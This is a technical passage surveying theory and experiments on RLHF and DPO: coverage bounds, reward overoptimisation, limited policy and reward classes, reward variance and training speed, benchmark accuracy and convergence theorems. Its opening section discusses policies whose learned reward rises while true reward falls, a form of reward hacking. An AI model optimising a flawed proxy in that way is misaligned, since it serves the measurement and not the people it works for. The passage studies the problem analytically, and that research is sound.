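Coverage theory correctly predicts that the true reward can fall while the learned reward rises, and that data from the current policy reduce this problem. The collapse of DPO under a weak penalty is also consistent with the theory. The theory is much less accurate about how fast the true reward falls.

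For Best-of-N, the bound on the loss from reward mistakes grows like $\sqrt N$, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 draws multiplies it by 7.7. In the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the term that lowers the true reward is $b\,d^2$, which is proportional to the KL divergence and grows only 1.7-fold over the same range. The bound is still correct, and on some problems the loss does grow like $\sqrt N$. In these experiments, the reward models' errors were not concentrated enough among the highest-scoring responses to cause that growth.

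Worst-case reasoning is also wrong about which method overoptimises at a lower KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed more KL divergence than Best-of-N to overoptimise, even though a policy trained with PPO can have a far larger coverage coefficient at the same KL divergence, as in the opening example. Much of PPO's KL divergence from the initial policy apparently had little to do with the reward.

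Harmless changes of this kind can make the coverage coefficient very large. The coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so with a reward error of 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the change-of-measure bound is vacuous for every policy more than 9.2 nats from the reference policy. If a policy makes many small, independent changes throughout a long response, the coefficient is closer to $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or about 500 million at 10 nats. A model that has only learned to write "it's" instead of "it is" could reach such values without losing any true reward.

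The failure in the opening example therefore requires a large coverage coefficient, but the coefficient can be large without that failure. The restricted coverage measures from the linear and smooth theories would exclude such harmless changes, but to use them, a developer would need to know which differences between responses the reward model can score wrongly.

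## Whether training finds the policy the theorems assume

A reward model helps only if training finds a policy that does well under it. Most of the theorems assume an exact optimum, but developers take a limited number of noisy gradient steps on a network that generates one token at a time.

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true reward of a policy minus its KL penalty. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy of any kind, $\pi_\Pi$ for the best one the network can represent, $\pi_{\hat r}$ for the representable policy that is best under the learned reward, and $\pi_T$ for the policy after $T$ training steps. The total loss is then

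$$\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_\Pi)}_{\text{representation}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_\Pi)-V(\pi_{\hat r})}_{\text{reward model}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_{\hat r})-V(\pi_T)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The optimisation loss can be negative, unlike the representation and reward-model losses. For example, if the exactly optimal policy gives an overrated response 75% of the time, a run that stops early does better.

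Representation loss arises because the exact optimum is a distribution over whole responses. To match it, a language model must give the first token "Cyril" a probability that reflects the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over every continuation the reference policy might write. This probability always exists, but a given network may not be able to compute it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that reweighting a language model by even a linear reward may produce a distribution with no explicit token-by-token form.

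### When the reward or policy class is too small

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO when one of the model classes is too small. It first assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, so there is no optimisation loss.

Their main example has three responses. A and B have the same positive reward, here 1, and C has reward 0. The reference policy produces all three equally often. C's features lie halfway between those of A and B, so a policy that depends on a weighted sum of the features has probabilities proportional to $e^u$, $e^{-u}$ and 1 for A, B and C. Such a policy can make A or B more likely than C, but not both. The table gives $V$ for $\beta=0.1$.

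| Which class is limited to these features | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then produces a policy that gives A (or B) nearly every time. DPO has to fit all the comparisons at once, but raising A above C pushes B below C by the same amount, so the comparisons cancel and the best fit is the reference policy. If only the reward is limited, the same cancellation makes the learned reward constant, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO fits the comparisons exactly.

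Shi and colleagues prove that these rankings hold generally. When only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and fresh comparisons from the current policy don't always close the gap. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward class is too small. If both classes are too small in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, though online DPO can beat both. If both are too small but one is larger than the other, either method can do better.

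RLHF's 0.89 depends on exact optimisation. At the reference policy ($u=0$), moving towards A and moving towards B improve $V$ equally, so the gradient is zero and exact gradient steps starting there never move the policy. Sampling noise would eventually move it away, since $u=0$ is a minimum of $V$ for this $\beta$, but the theorem does not bound how long that takes.

With limited data, the methods can perform differently even when both classes are large enough. In another construction, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model needs only those $k$ weights for the first token. DPO's policy also has to account for the second token when choosing the first, which can make all $d$ weights matter. Given the correct weights for the second token, a reward model trained with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights has an error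 of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$.

With $k=10$, $d=4{,}096$ and constants of 1, the two bounds are 0.09 and 0.41 for 10,000 comparisons. The second, $d/n$, shrinks faster as $n$ grows, and beyond about 200,000 comparisons the bounds no longer prove an advantage for RLHF. An exhaustive search for the $k$ relevant features has an error of order $k\log d/n$, which keeps the advantage at every $n$, but such a search is usually impractical.

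The experiments used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and another GPT-2 Large model as the true reward. Shi and colleagues limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF and online DPO ranked as predicted when only the policy or only the reward model was limited. When both were limited, a gap remained, which they attribute to a very weak reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards, especially when data were scarce. But freezing layers also changes how easily gradient steps can improve a network, so these results don't cleanly separate what the network can represent from how well training optimises it.

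When both classes were large enough, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew with the scale of the rewards. The theory offers a reason. With a suitable choice of which responses to compare, online DPO follows the gradient of $V$ up to a correction, whose relative size is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\,\sigma'(R_{\max}+\delta)}$$

if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and every learned gap is within $\delta$ of the true one. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.5$ this is 0.32, but for $R_{\max}=5$ and $\delta=1$ it is 39, too large to guarantee anything.

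### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Gradient training needs the reward model to separate the responses that the policy actually gives. Suppose each response $y$ has its own adjustable score $\theta_y$, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The average learned reward $\bar r$ changes with $\theta_y$ at the rate $\pi(y)(\hat r(y)-\bar r)$. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

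$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2(\hat r(y)-\bar r)^2\;\le\;\sum_y\pi(y)(\hat r(y)-\bar r)^2=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)].$$

If the learned reward hardly varies across the policy's own responses, the gradient is tiny.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a small gradient caused by low reward variance does not grow quickly, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. For any differentiable network that generates text token by token, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time of at least order $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the learned reward under the starting policy, averaged over training prompts. The theorem treats training as continuous movement along exact gradients.

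A ranking can be perfect while the variance is low. Here are two reward models for the question about the South African president:

| Response | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Zuma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, and model 2 ranks only two correctly. Suppose the policy starts out giving the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time, almost never writes nonsense, and is trained without a KL penalty. Raising the share of Ramaphosa answers to 90% then takes about 9.9 units of training time with model 2 and 990 with model 1. Rescaling both models' scores to the same range wouldn't help, because the gap between the nonsense answer and the other two makes up nearly all of model 1's range.

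Optimiser failure explains only part of the slowdown. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, even the exact optimum under model 1 gives the Ramaphosa answer only 22% of the time.

For policies with a separate score for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that, from any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response $y$ a very high score and misranks nearly everything else. Training time with this model is at most proportional to $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so poor coverage also slows the optimiser. They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy.

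They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, with the reward model ARMO-RM as the true reward. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those from UltraFeedback. A sixth kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows some of these models alongside the true reward, with scores on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
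|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell.

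After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because it comes from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. One reward model, with a low RewardBench score of 65.4, gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in learned reward, but not in true reward. Reward variance determines how fast the policy changes, but the reward model's accuracy still affects the direction of that change.

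### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Best-of-N takes no gradient steps, so it needs only a reward model that ranks responses correctly. Accuracy should therefore predict Best-of-N results better than training results, and *RewardBench 2* reports this pattern. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. With PPO, accuracy was useful only for identifying the weakest of 17 reward models.

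PPO results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even when the reward model had a top benchmark score. This fits the theorem that different policies need different reward models. Coverage could also explain the result, because picking the best of 16 responses stays close to the reference policy, while PPO can move far from it.

Other benchmarks give mixed results:

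- *Personalized RewardBench* finds rank correlations of only 0.26 with Best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.
- *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, the accuracy of the verdicts had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policy's performance. A score that also checked the reasons reached 0.95.
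- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained over 60%.

Accuracy may still matter despite the low correlations. In *R-Align*, all the verdict accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to reveal much of a relationship. The high correlations need independent confirmation, because in each case the researchers who proposed the measure also chose the tests of policy quality. The results do support the claim that the content of the test matters, so a single accuracy figure can't substitute for the reward error in a regret bound.

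### Convergence theorems for neural policies

Some theorists analyse the optimiser directly. Their bilevel methods for online RLHF adjust the reward while tracking how the best policy responds to it.

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization*, give a convergence theorem for such a method. Let $\Phi$ measure how well the reward model predicts choices between responses from its own best policy. After $T$ reward updates, with $K$ policy updates for each, the squared gap from the best value is at most of order

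$$\frac1{T^2}+\frac1{s^2K^2}+\frac1{s^2n}+\frac1B+s^2+\epsilon_{\text{bias}}+\epsilon_{\text{approx}}^2+m^{-1/6}D^7.$$

Here $n$ and $B$ are batch sizes and $s$ is a small number that the method uses to approximate the gradient. The two $\epsilon$ terms measure what the networks can't represent. The last term depends on the width $m$ and depth $D$ of the network that estimates future rewards. Reducing the terms that depend on sampling and updates to $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ samples, or 10 million for $\epsilon=0.01$.

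More samples don't reduce the last term. The squared gap can't exceed 1, but with two layers and constants of 1, this term stays above 1 until the width passes 4 trillion. With 32 layers, the width would have to exceed $10^{63}$.

The assumptions are also demanding. One, gradient domination, requires that $\sqrt{\mu}\,(\Phi^*-\Phi)\le\|\nabla\Phi\|$ for some positive $\mu$. The gradient can then vanish only where $\Phi$ is at its maximum, which removes the main difficulty of training a neural network. Another is that every small change in the policy's weights changes its behaviour by at least a fixed proportion. Transformers violate this, because doubling an attention layer's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every output the same.

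The objective is also a problem. Gaur and colleagues score the reward model by the average probability it gives to people's choices, rather than by the logarithm of that probability. If people prefer an answer 73% of the time, this score is highest when the model predicts 100%. Even a perfectly optimised reward model would therefore exaggerate the gaps between rewards.

Later methods need fewer samples. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a sample complexity of $\epsilon^{-3}$, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) gives $\epsilon^{-2}$. The 2026 paper calls a policy class realisable if the class can represent every Boltzmann policy, meaning every policy whose probabilities are proportional to an exponentiated value.

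Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, also reach a sample complexity of $\epsilon^{-2}$, without assuming gradient domination. They construct a smooth policy class that violates gradient domination even though the value estimates can be exact. The condition also fails at the reference policy in the three-response example of Shi and colleagues.

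The proposed solution is a KL penalty strong enough to make the objective well behaved near the reference policy. In the three-response example, $\beta=0.5$ would remove the trap, but only by making the reference policy the best one in the class. The theorem allows networks with many layers, but it requires that the weights vary only along a fixed number of directions and that a fixed set of features represent all the value functions exactly. It guarantees a small gradient for the reward objective, not a global optimum. The experiments used a two-action problem and a simulated walking robot.

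Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, prove global convergence for a form of online DPO with fixed features and a limit on how far the weights can move. Without an added penalty, their proof works only if $\beta$ times the distance moved is below 0.174. If features have length at most 1, the implied reward gap between two responses is then at most 0.35, so the model can never predict more than a 59% chance that people prefer one response to the other. Adding a sufficiently strong penalty for neglecting the reference policy's responses extends the result to all permitted weights. Training then converges to the optimum of the penalised objective, which may not have the highest true reward.

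None of these theorems covers a transformer trained as in practice, where all its weights can change and the number of PPO or DPO steps is limited. The result closest to practice, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, applies to a frozen language model with a trainable last layer.

### How coverage limits computation

Even with fixed features, a good response that the base model rarely gives can be expensive to find. Foster and colleagues count how many responses an algorithm must sample, separately from how many it must have judged. Their policies reweight the reference policy by a linear function of $d$ features, and $C$ is the largest ratio between the best regularised policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. With rewards capped at 1, they prove that on some problems every algorithm must either have a constant fraction of all possible responses judged or draw at least on the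 order of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\right\}$$

samples. The problem hides one good response. An algorithm can sample from the reference policy until that response appears, or try different weights until one makes it likely, and both are slow.

For 4,096 features, this expression is at most about 3,000, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $C$. It shows that coverage is a limit on computation as well as on data, but it doesn't prove that alignment is impractical for a model of that size.

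XPO needs few judgements, but nobody knows how to solve its training problem efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that explores only with policies from the linear class can guarantee both few judgements and polynomial running time, so changing the training objective isn't enough in general.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids this limit by using more computation to generate responses. It draws many responses from the reference policy but collects judgements only on pairs whose features differ in a new direction. It then fits a reward and ignores that reward wherever the features are still unfamiliar. Like the chi-squared sampler, it produces a response by accepting or rejecting draws from the reference policy. The number of judgements doesn't grow with $C$, but each response takes about $C$ draws, even after training ends, so a user would wait for about 1,000 drafts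 per answer if $C$ is 1,000.

Exploring token by token can take far fewer samples. Suppose the reference policy gives each token of a good 100-token answer a probability of 90%. It writes the whole answer about once in 38,000 attempts, but no single token is hard to find. Foster and colleagues prove that coverage of individual tokens can replace coverage of whole responses, provided the best policy has a token-by-token form within the linear class.
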